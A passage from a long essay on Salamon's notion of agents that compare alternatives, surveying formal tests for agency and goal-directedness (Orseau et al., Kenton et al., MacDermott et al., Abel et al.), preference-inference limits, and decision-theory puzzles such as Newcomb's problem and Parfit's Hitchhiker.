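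The slope is part of the route to the left, not a representation of it, so we can't change one without changing the other. But we can change the 52 in Bob's memory without touching the ferry, and the ferry can sink without changing the 52. This separation allows a would-value to be wrong. It also lets Bob take account of a late arrival that hasn't happened, while the pebble responds only to the ground beneath it.

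A pair of scales is harder to classify. If the left pan holds 66 grams and the right pan holds 52, the scales tip to the left. The weights are separate parts, we can vary each one, and the comparison between them causes the movement. If Bob's designer used the scales to steer Bob, with one gram for each unit of would-value, the scales would be the part of Bob that compares the would-values. The same scales on a grocer's counter aren't a CSA, because the weight of a bag of flour isn't an estimate of what would happen if the scales tipped towards it.

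The accuracy of Bob's weights can't explain this, since Salamon allows would-values to be as arbitrary as the 500 for staying in the depot. In her definition, the algorithm "labels" a number as what would happen if it took an action, but the definition doesn't specify what makes a weight in a pan such a label. Barta was right to ask for this missing part, though he was wrong that a pebble meets the definition.

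## Formal tests for telling agents from other systems

Barta was left asking which observations of a system would count as evidence that it has considered several alternatives. Machine learning researchers have since proposed tests for a closely related question, whether a system is an agent or pursues a goal. They weren't trying to define CSAs, and they distinguish agents from other systems differently than Salamon does. But their tests use calculations instead of intuitions about pebbles, so we can work out how each would classify Bob and the machine that reads his policy off a card.

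Most of these tests build on what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. It is usually easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and asking which move would help than by studying its circuits. In Dennett's view, we are justified in crediting a system with goals and beliefs when doing so helps us predict it.

### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. Their test takes a record of everything a system received and everything it did in response. It then compares two kinds of hypothesis about the record. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs straight to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes an action that is best for that goal, with some rate of error. Let M_d be the probability of the recorded actions, averaged over all the devices the observer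 considers, and let M_g be the same thing averaged over all the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given the record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the demonstration, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depends only on what is in the square ahead and which way it last moved. With 6 kinds of square and 4 directions, there are 24 possible situations. A device assigns one of 4 moves to each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible devices. The figures below are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so the lower figure indicates the better description.

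| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (92%) |

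For the trip to the magenta balloon, M_g is about 940 times as large as M_d (e^(18.16 − 11.31)), so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9%. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach. Neither description predicts the random triangle well, but the test has only those two possible results.

Orseau and colleagues discuss some familiar systems informally. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They also discuss a network in the Go program AlphaGo that can play well without any search. It is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its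 numerical weights, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it. The calculation does not determine whether anything inside the network compares moves.

The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so Bob and the machine with the card get the same M_d, the same M_g and the same verdict, however long we watch them. The same is true of any two systems that always respond in the same way, so no purely behavioural test can distinguish a CSA from a look-up table with the same outputs.

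The choice of hypotheses also matters. The devices could include every computer program, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that shorter programs count for more. But some of those programs contain an interpreter that reads a description of a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding only the fixed length of the interpreter, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never rise above a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, which lowers the weight of programs that use the interpreter.

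In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two more objections. First, the test has nothing to compress when a system has few possible behaviours. Bob, for example, has only nine policies, so naming one takes 3.2 bits, and a description of Bob's goal could hardly be shorter. Second, a system may do the ideal thing by accident. If a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe, the test may imply that the rock wants to stop the water.

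### Planners and rewards

Suppose we already know that a system pursues something. Its behaviour still may not reveal what it pursues or how well it does so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people value by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out two things at once. One is a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The pair fits the observed policy π if

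p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, since the planner could ignore the reward and return π regardless. These four pairs all produce Bob's policy of taking the bridge on clear mornings and the ferry on jammed ones:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest reward | money earned |
| takes the action with the lowest reward | money lost |
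| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Bob does, 0 for anything else |
| ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy | 0 for everything |

The third pair uses the trivial utility function from the pebble argument. The fourth describes the machine with the card. An observer who knows Bob's whole policy and everything about the roads can't choose between them, and watching him on more mornings won't help.

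One would expect simplicity to help. Scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Given any pair that fits, a few more instructions apply the planner to the reward and output the policy, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for some small number c. And given the policy, a few more instructions build the fourth pair in the table, the planner p_π that always returns π together with a reward of zero:

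K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c′

Together, these imply that no pair that fits is more than c + c′ simpler than the fourth. The same reasoning applies to the third pair. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few instructions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider correct for a human is much more complex than these degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An accurate planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is less persuasive for Bob, whose intended pair is very short. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone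 could invent one in which the correct pair has a one-character name.

Reversing the sign makes little difference to whether something is a CSA, though it would be disastrous for a machine trying to give people what they want. A procedure that assigns −66 to the bridge and −52 to the ferry and takes the lower number is still making Bob's comparison. The fourth pair is the important one here because it replaces the comparison with a stored answer.

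Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which limit the possible planners or rewards and can't come from observation alone. Orseau and colleagues' test gives definite answers because it includes such assumptions. Under these assumptions, the only possible goals in the grid are the four balloons, and agents are either rational or make random errors.

### Changing what the actions do

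A planner is a function from rewards to policies, and watching Bob on ordinary mornings shows only the policy his planner returns for one reward. We can learn more by changing what Bob's actions lead to. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock in the pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

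Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but there is ice on the floor, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese (U) with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, so that q = 0.1, these two figures change places. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start going left.

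To describe this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a "mechanism", a second variable that represents how the first one depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter holds every other variable fixed, sets one mechanism to w and then to w′, and checks whether

P(rule given do(w)) ≠ P(rule given do(w′))

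If changing a mechanism changes the rule, an arrow goes from that mechanism to the rule. The mouse's rule responds to both p and q. To find out which one concerns something the mouse wants for its own sake, the experimenter cuts X off from its effects, so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The rule then no longer responds to p, the slipperiness of the ice. It still responds to q, because nothing in the diagram depends on U and so there is no such link to cut. But the response to q disappears if the experimenter cuts D off from its effects, because the mouse's choice then affects nothing. The algorithm therefore labels D as a decision, U as its utility, and X as neither.

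The test takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on them, and returns a diagram showing the decisions, the utilities and which agent each belongs to. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that the agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make all the changes needed. Some ordinary situations violate these assumptions. If a person and a robot that helps them want exactly the same thing, the test counts them as one agent. If one agent's action affects another agent's payoff but not its own, the test can miss the first agent.

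"Discovering Agents" classifies an ordinary thermostat as a non-agent because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if we rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for many programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy won't adapt once training stops.

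This test can distinguish Bob from the machine with the card. Suppose somebody tells both machines that the customer now pays 200 for punctuality, which makes the ferry the better route even on a clear morning. Bob switches to the ferry. The other machine still reads "clear: bridge" and takes the bridge. They made identical deliveries at the old price, but only Bob was using the value of the deliveries to decide what to do.

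This result depends on the size of the card. With a bigger card that reads "clear and 100: bridge; clear and 200: ferry; jammed: ferry", the second machine would change its route along with Bob. The bigger card has no line for a payment of 180, but somebody could add one. Any news reaches Bob as an input, so if Bob has finitely many possible inputs, some table gives Bob's response to each. A machine using that table would pass every test that works by telling it about a change.

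*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' idea as the basis for functional agency, its term for agency that depends on how a system functions and not on whether it has experiences. In its wording, the system would adapt if it were *aware* that its decisions had different effects, so the definition relies on the system learning of the change. A person who learns of a price rise must then work out what to do about it, whereas a machine with a large enough lookup table would simply select a different entry.

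In practice, the table quickly grows too large to manage. If the traffic report gives two percentages, as in the 10,201-line version of Bob's card, and the payment can take a thousand values, the table needs about 10 million lines. If the ferry fare can also take a thousand values, it needs about 10 billion. So a small machine that responds correctly to many changes nobody prepared it for is probably not using a table, though it may be using a short rule that never calculates a payoff for either route.

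The test also classifies some systems differently from Salamon. Bob in the depot, with would-values stuck at 3, 1 and 500, is a CSA, but it isn't an agent under the test because it will ignore a change in the payment. Birds' wings would presumably have evolved differently in thinner air, so evolution seems to pass the test, although Salamon counts it as a non-CSA. Adapting to consequences and comparing represented alternatives often occur together, but a system can do either without the other.

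### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a more technical version of the problem with the bigger card. One can draw the same causal model with separate mechanism variables or with all the variables treated alike. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the first kind of drawing, and Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues also wanted a measure of degree instead of a yes-or-no answer, and a method that people could run on actual programs, so they returned to behaviour and measured how well a goal predicts it.

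Their test starts with a policy, a model or simulation of what its actions lead to, and a utility function U that it might be pursuing. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. This lets them predict what a system with this goal would do at each level of competence without assuming anything else about it. For a single decision, the predictions have the form

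P(d given s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

where s is what the system observes, d is the action, U(d, s) is its expected utility, and the sum runs over all the actions d′. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system takes the better action more and more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(d given s) − log(1/n)]

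where n is the number of actions, and the average is over what the system actually does. It measures how much better the goal predicts the system than random guessing would.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 for the right direction. The average log-probability is then

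0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing would give log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Bob chooses among three actions and always takes the one that earns most, so its score for earning money is the maximum possible, log 3 (1.10). The machine with the card has the same policy and the same score. Bob in the depot also scores 1.10, because it always takes the action that earns *least*, which a negative β predicts perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy can score highly by doing as badly as possible, and say that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

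They also ran the test on a small simulated world in which a program has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the program's actions more random, its score fell from 2.4 to nearly zero. For programs that had learned the best policy, the score was 37.8 with one goal square and 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. When they let the test search for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the test could fit a utility function that rewarded only those.

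The score depends heavily on what the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum, for the same reason that the trivial utility function fits everything. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as where the program ends up. But even then, a pebble can score as high as the perfect mouse. Suppose the pebble sits on a ridge that we tilt left or right at random, its action is the direction it rolls, and the utility depends on its final height. It always rolls to the lower side, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of being low, the same as the mouse. This may be acceptable if agency is a matter of degree, since 0.69 is very small compared with 37.8. But the score gives no reason to say that the mouse chooses and the pebble doesn't.

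Relying only on behaviour also makes it harder to distinguish a system's goals from its means of achieving them. Suppose Bob's choices affect its earnings only through its arrival time and its costs. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that Bob's MEG score for some goal about arrival times and costs will be at least as high as its score for any goal about money. With Kenton and colleagues' method, one can cut the link between punctuality and payment and see whether Bob still hurries. MEG is also unreliable when conditions change, because it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system usually meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring it under experimental changes like those Kenton and colleagues use.

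### Looking inside the machine

They also acknowledge that testing how a system works might be better than testing how it behaves. If we could reconstruct the algorithm inside a trained network, we might find out which goals it represents and whether those goals would persist if circumstances changed. In 2024 they thought the study of networks' internal workings was not yet advanced enough for this, and hoped in the meantime to apply their score to goals about a network's internal states.

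*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test based on a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation and has to form beliefs about the rest. The test starts with a complete description of the machine's internal states and how they change, and checks whether they can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part of such a problem. How the machine came to exist doesn't affect the result, so the skill of a thermostat's designers doesn't count in the thermostat's favor.

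The test requires the interpretation to be consistent with how the states change, a stricter requirement than Barta's for the pebble. But a machine with no outputs can still count as acting under a consistent interpretation, even though its actions exist only in that interpretation. A test for CSAs would need to exclude such cases, since Salamon requires the comparison to cause what the machine does.

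For a machine as simple as Bob, we can check this by raising the 52 in its memory to 70 and seeing whether it takes the ferry. This test uses the kind of causal condition that Chalmers imposed on computations. The machine with the card has no such number to raise, however big its card is. An experiment on internal states can therefore distinguish two systems that respond identically to everything outside them.

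### Does every verdict depend on a frame?

Someone still has to decide which parts of Bob are the memory cells. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such decisions are unavoidable. They adopt a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

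The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick might include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use, as Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged about their own test. If the true utility is missing from the list of variables, their algorithm will label one of its causes as the utility. Any behaviour fits some goal, so we also need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Finally, we can regard a rule that gives different outputs for different inputs as adaptive or as one fixed rule.

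This last choice matters for Bob's card. The machine that reads the card changes its route when the report changes, so it adapts in one sense, but it never changes its rule. If adapting requires changing the rule, Bob doesn't adapt either, because it always runs the same search with the same formula. And if we draw the boundary around both the card and the person who writes it, the combined system will respond to a new price, because the person will write a new card.

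Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the number of agents depends on the choice of boundary. In some learning programs, a critic estimates the reward from each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. A detailed diagram of such a program shows two agents, because the critic aims at accuracy and the actor aims at a high estimate. A coarser diagram shows only one. The coarser boundary is the useful one for Salamon's definition, because the critic supplies the would-values and the actor acts on them, so the two parts together make up the CSA.

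Abel and colleagues seem right that every test needs such choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary doesn't follow. McCarthy and Hayes thought some divisions of the world were better than others, and even if several are equally good, most possible ones will be useless for a particular question. Kenton and colleagues suggest that we should know how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible, but mention predictive power as a candidate. They also say their argument is purely philosophical so far, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof that agency depends on one.

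The results depend on the frame, but they are not a matter of opinion. Once we have specified Bob's boundary, memory cells and motor, raising the 52 to 70 either sends Bob to the ferry or doesn't. Barta could choose a frame that makes the pebble an agent, but the pebble would pass this test only if he found parts of it that store numbers and control its movement.

### Four systems compared

The next table applies the tests to a pebble, a thermostat and two chess-playing systems. The first chess system is a program that searches through its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best result it can force. The second is a look-up table that stores the first program's move for every position, which would take far more memory than anyone could build. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from applying the test but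 doesn't appear in any of the papers.

| System | Orseau and colleagues: which description fits better? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | MacDermott and colleagues: how well does a goal predict it? | Would changing its stored would-values change its action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | device | no | 0.69 for rolling to the lower side* | it has none* |
| Thermostat | borderline | not by itself, but yes with its designers | up to 0.69 per reading for keeping to the setting* | it has none* |
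| Look-up table | agent, if it plays well* | not by itself, but yes with the process that filled it* | same as the tree-searching program* | it has none* |
| Tree-searching program | agent, if it plays well* | yes, if it learns of the change* | high for winning, if it plays well* | yes* |

The two chess players must get the same verdict in both behavioural columns because they play the same moves. The other two columns distinguish them, but the column for Kenton and colleagues does so only if we define "learning of a change" strictly.

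Suppose we change the rules of chess so that a player with no legal move wins instead of drawing. If we change the line of code that scores such positions, the tree-searching program will find different moves in many endgames. The look-up table has no equivalent line to change, so it will keep playing the old moves unless we rewrite every entry the new rule affects. It would then play as well as the program, but somebody would first have to work out the new moves, so the comparison of alternatives would have taken place outside the table.

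## When a designer gains by building in alternatives

The chess table and the tree-searching program play the same moves, so a builder who only wants to win games has no obvious reason to prefer the program. Salamon drew her distinction partly to find out when a builder would have such a reason. In her outline, she starts by assuming nothing about the world the machine will work in. The best design may then be a bundle of wires that happens to have useful effects. For example, if a lever gives a reward as long as something heavy sits on it, a brick would be the best design for Bob.

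### Copying the builder's reasoning

Salamon then adds what she calls the policy-equivalence assumption. Bob's actions affect the world, and so may the actions Bob would have taken on other inputs, because a predictor can respond to them. Bob's wiring has no other effects. If V(w) is the payoff the builder expects from wiring w, and π_w is the policy that w produces, then

V(w) = V(w′) whenever π_w = π_w′

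The builder can therefore look for the best policy, π*, and use any wiring that produces it. She can, for example, copy her own reasoning into Bob. When Bob hears the traffic report, it runs the calculation she would have used to find π*, then does what π* prescribes for that report. To estimate what would happen if it followed a policy, Bob uses her estimate of what would happen if she built a machine that followed it. Salamon identifies UDT with this approach, in which an agent acts on the policy its creator would have chosen.

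The builder can be an ordinary CDT agent. If she builds Bob before Newcomb's predictor examines it, her choice of Bob's policy causes the prediction, so she expects far more money from a Bob that takes one box than from a Bob that takes both. A Bob that reasons from her standpoint takes one box, although she would take both if she faced the boxes herself. Bob also pays in counterfactual mugging if she built it before the coin toss.

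Salamon extends this to builders who think like TDT agents. Such a builder may see herself as choosing the algorithm that both she and a paperclip-maker will send into a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. As long as the payoff depends only on the algorithm's outputs, she too can build in her own reasoning about which policy is best.

None of this favours a CSA. Under the assumption, a card with π* written on it is worth exactly as much because it produces the same policy, so the assumption shows only that deliberation does no harm.

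### What limited computation adds

Salamon thinks a CSA beats a hard-coded policy only when computation is limited. A builder who already knows π* can write it down, but finding it may take far too much computation. A chess program only has to answer the move its opponent made, so it can spend all its computation on that position.

There are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. Tromp (2025) estimated this in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by drawing 2 million random positions from a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ that includes every legal one. For each position drawn, he and his helpers looked for a game leading to it or a proof that no such game exists, and they found that roughly one in 18 was legal.

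Suppose every position offers 30 moves and a program looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It examines about 30⁶ = 729 million positions for each move it makes, or about 29 billion in a game where it makes 40 moves. Filling in a table by the same method would mean examining about 3.5 × 10⁵³ positions. At a billion billion positions per second, the game would take a tiny fraction of a second and the table about 10²⁸ years. The builder could leave out positions that would not arise in sensible play, but she would first have to identify them.

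More generally, suppose that working out the best action for one input takes c units of work, that there are N possible inputs, and that the machine will face k of them. Filling in the table takes Nc units and deliberating each time takes kc, so deliberating takes less work when k is less than N. Bob's original traffic report has only two values, so the card saves work from the third morning on. When the report gives a percentage for each route, the card has 10,201 lines. At 300 deliveries a year, Bob could deliberate every morning for 34 years before the card saved him any work.

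But this compares a CSA only with a table. The rule "take the ferry if its chance is more than 37.5 points higher" covers all 10,201 reports with almost no computation and compares no payoffs. We could find it with a little algebra because Bob's problem is simple. Nobody has such a rule for perfect chess, though trained chess networks may come closer to one than Salamon could have expected in 2009. Limited computation therefore favours CSAs when there are many possible inputs, the machine will meet few of them, and no good short rule is available. Salamon claimed only that computational limits are "part of the answer".

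She also asked whether the ability to focus computation tells us what *type* of CSA to build. It seems to, and the answer is awkward for her derivation of UDT. If what Bob does on one input never affects what happens on another, the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each input:

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) × v(x, π(x))

Here v(x, a) is the payoff from taking action a on input x. Taking the best action for each input separately then gives the best policy, so Bob can wait for the report and ignore the other possible reports. In counterfactual mugging, what happens on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, and an agent that considers only the input it received refuses to pay. A Bob that compared whole policies would have to consider every input before responding to the first. In chess, that would take at least as much computation as filling in the table. Salamon first gives Bob the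 builder's view of all possible inputs, but then recommends CSAs because they can ignore most of those inputs.

### When the wiring matters

Salamon warns that a CSA may be a bad choice when its computation has important effects, such as heat, apart from the actions it produces. If Bob's circuits warm the ice cream it delivers, a machine with a card may earn more from the same route. She suspects that these side effects would become more important after a technological singularity, when matter might be arranged to compute close to the limits of physics. They could then be as important as the computation's result.

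The assumption also fails if others respond to the wiring itself. Suppose a customer opens Bob's case and finds a would-value for stealing the parcel. Bob would never steal it, because that value is far too low, but the customer prefers a machine that doesn't consider theft at all. Two machines with the same policy then earn different amounts. Newcomb's predictor doesn't cause this problem, even if it predicts by scanning Bob's circuits, because it fills the box according to what it expects Bob to do. Yudkowsky and Soares's "fair" problems meet nearly the same condition.

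One reader of the outline pointed out that speed is also an effect of wiring. An agent has to decide in time to act, and the reader saw no important difference between this and any other way the choice of algorithm affects the outcome. The objection is a good one, because Salamon's case for CSAs depends on the cost of computation, and once that cost counts, two wirings with the same policy are no longer equally good. We can repair the argument by charging for it:

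V(w) = V(π_w) − C(w)

where C(w) is the cost of designing and running the wiring. The builder should then choose a CSA if the best one scores higher than the best table or short rule, even if its policy falls somewhat short of π*. But copying her reasoning into Bob is no longer free, and she may do better to install a rougher version.

### Builders who make other kinds of agent

The builder uses her own meaning of "should" to decide what "should" ought to mean for Bob, and we can ask where hers came from. If another designer built her, the same question applies to that designer. Salamon calls this regress non-vicious. We can take any decision theory X and work out when its followers would build agents with theory Y, without first knowing which theory is right.

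In Newcomb's problem, a CDT builder makes a one-boxer if she builds before the forecast. If the predictor has already forecast what she would build and what it would do, and has filled the boxes accordingly, she can no longer affect the contents, so she makes a two-boxer and expects to gain $1,000 by it. An EDT builder makes a one-boxer even then, because having built one is evidence that the opaque box is full. A CDT builder therefore doesn't always make another CDT agent, and what she makes depends on when she builds. The machine that Salamon calls a UDT agent ignores what happened after its construction, but it may still treat earlier events as settled.

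Salamon says that a UDT builder has similar reasons for making agents that use "could" and "should". If such a builder always made more UDT agents, UDT would be stable, unlike CDT. But stability isn't enough to make a theory correct. For example, an agent that always took the alphabetically first action might build another of its kind because "alphabetical machine" came first on its list.

The method has another difficulty when two agents can see each other's policies. Suppose I can choose any rule that assigns "cooperate" or "defect" to each of your policies, and you can choose any such rule for mine. If you have n policies, I have 2ⁿ, and if I have m, you have 2ᵐ, so each of us must have more policies than the other, which is impossible. Salamon listed this as an unsolved problem. Programs such as FairBot avoid it because programs can express only some of the possible rules.

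Much of the outline remained a sketch. Salamon gives the claim about limited computation only one sentence and a short chess example, and she doesn't argue for the similarity between UDT and CDT builders. She planned a survey of which types of CSA would create which others but didn't publish it. Rayhawk added an item about uncertainty over an algorithm's output, in which he mentions his "gimmick" for handling part of the problem but describes only its starting point, a prior belief about tables of conditional probabilities.

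### What an organism gains by representing values

The outline also leaves open how evolution came to make people approximate CSAs. Natural selection doesn't reason, so it has no reasoning to copy into an organism, and the derivation of UDT doesn't apply. The argument about limited resources still applies, because a brain uses energy and a genome can't list a response to every situation.

In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher Spurrett (2018) asks when an organism benefits from having preferences. He defines a preference as an internal state, conscious or not, that represents the expected value of an action or situation. Such a state is close to a would-value. An animal can behave as though it were maximising something without having preferences in this sense.

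Spurrett argues that preferences help an animal choose efficiently among actions that require the same body. An action may use up energy, water and time or expose the animal to predators, and it may bring food, rest, a mate or a nesting site. These drawbacks and benefits change with the animal's condition and surroundings, and the animal can't run to water and to food at once. If it can put the drawbacks and benefits on a single scale, it can compare drinking with eating. Calories can't serve as that scale because sometimes the scarce resource is water or time.

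Preferences aren't always worth having. A car's air bag inflates when a sensor detects a crash, and since it has no other use, it has no alternatives to compare. Sea slugs eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they don't need to represent the eggs as a bad meal. Spurrett therefore limits his claim to body parts with alternative uses, in environments where simple cues aren't a reliable guide to what matters. Even then, selection will favour preferences only if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and evolution can reach a design that has them.

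The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that most animals can manage with a fairly fixed hierarchy of drives, because signals from inside the body are reliable. Spurrett replies that bodily needs are hard to track even when no signal is deceptive. Artificial sweeteners, for example, trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. A strictly fixed hierarchy also wastes opportunities. An animal in which thirst always overrode hunger would give up any amount of food for a few drops of water. Spurrett allows, however, that if drives represent the strength of needs, Sterelny may be describing much the same thing in different terms.

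The evidence that some animals represent values is fairly strong. In experiments that Spurrett describes, monkeys chose between rewards by moving their eyes. Before each movement, activity in the neurons that controlled it varied with the reward the monkey could expect from looking that way. Such correlations provide internal evidence that a purely behavioural test can't, though they don't establish that the neurons' activity causes the choice.

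Animals also compare options in some situations but not others. Spurrett expects an animal to rank foods quite finely but to switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes some threshold. That makes sense if comparisons take a lot of resources. It means an animal may be a CSA when it picks a berry but not when it runs from a hawk.

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. He points to programs that learn from reward without a model of how the world works. Such a program tries an action, compares the reward with the predicted reward, and uses the difference to adjust its policy. He adds that programmers often help by specifying exactly what situation the program is in. These programs still suggest that an organism can have would-values without being able to predict the events that lead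 to a payoff. A program that stores a value for each action and takes the highest meets Salamon's definition, while one that stores only the winning action is a look-up table.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Silas Barta suggested that selection also shapes how organisms treat benefits they have already received. His essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* starts from Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Barta's version, you are dying in the desert, and Omega, a perfect predictor, will rescue you only if it predicts that you will give it one cent after you recover. Once you are safe, paying would only lose you the cent. A CDT agent would therefore refuse to pay, so Omega leaves it in the desert. Only agents that would pay survive to face the decision. Barta calls situations like this Parfitian filters.

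Barta thinks natural selection plays Omega's part. Parents make great sacrifices for their children, and genes that made parents unwilling to do so would tend to disappear. He describes both the parents and the hitchhiker as selfish but deciding in a way that natural selection or Omega favours. One could instead say that parents value their children's welfare and that the hitchhiker values Omega's having the cent. The two explanations predict the same behaviour, but he thinks his makes fewer assumptions. Following Drescher, he holds that an act can serve a goal without causing it, and he takes moral feelings to be one way people recognise this. That would explain why people in experiments stick to a moral verdict after the experimenter has removed every harmful consequence they could cite.

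One reader thought ordinary decision theory could handle all of this. Natural selection could have made people dislike breaking promises and show visible signs when they lie. The hitchhiker promises to pay, a human driver judges from the hitchhiker's manner that the promise is sincere, and the hitchhiker later pays because breaking it would feel worse than losing the money. Parents likewise care about their children. This seems a better account of people than Barta's, since we have independent evidence that parents love their children but no such evidence that hitchhikers love Omega. The reader's account doesn't cover Barta's own version, in which nobody makes a promise.

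Another reader denied that people maximise utility at all, saying that they mostly act to keep their feelings within tolerable limits and consciously compare options only when their habitual rules conflict. The defender of ordinary decision theory asked what such a person does when several options are tolerable, or none is. The reader answered that when none is acceptable, the person looks for more options. A designer might well copy this arrangement, because it reserves comparisons that take a lot of computation for cases the stored rules don't settle.

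Somebody else objected that an organism can get through a filter by fooling Omega, and will then do better than one that pays. How much better depends on the price. If rescue is worth R, payment costs c, and a cheat succeeds with probability q, cheating is the better policy when

q > 1 − c/R

If rescue is worth $1,000,000 (R) and the payment is one cent (c), a cheat would have to succeed more than 99.999999% of the time to come out ahead. If the payment is half of what rescue is worth, a success rate above 50% is enough. Cuckoos, for example, avoid the considerable effort of raising young by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

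Other readers thought Barta was confusing what spreads genes with what benefits parents. Caring for children spreads the parents' genes, so we can explain it without inventing a decision theory that makes selfish parents do it. One of these readers doubted that any existing theory would make a purely selfish parent care for children. Schwarz's later example comes close to such a case, since the son has children because his father faced the same choice, but it depends on both of them following FDT.

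Barta's critics also complained that he never said which decision theories would survive. He replied that the reasoning doesn't matter, since you might pay Omega out of honour, gratitude, fear of hell or a fondness for giving it money, and you would get out of the desert in every case. One critic noted that this makes the claim about survival nearly true by definition. Since the reasoning doesn't matter, Parfitian filters also satisfy Salamon's policy-equivalence assumption. A hitchhiker who pays the cent by reflex survives as surely as one who compares policies, so these filters can't explain why evolution produced organisms that weigh alternatives.

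## Chess programs and trained networks that act without visible search

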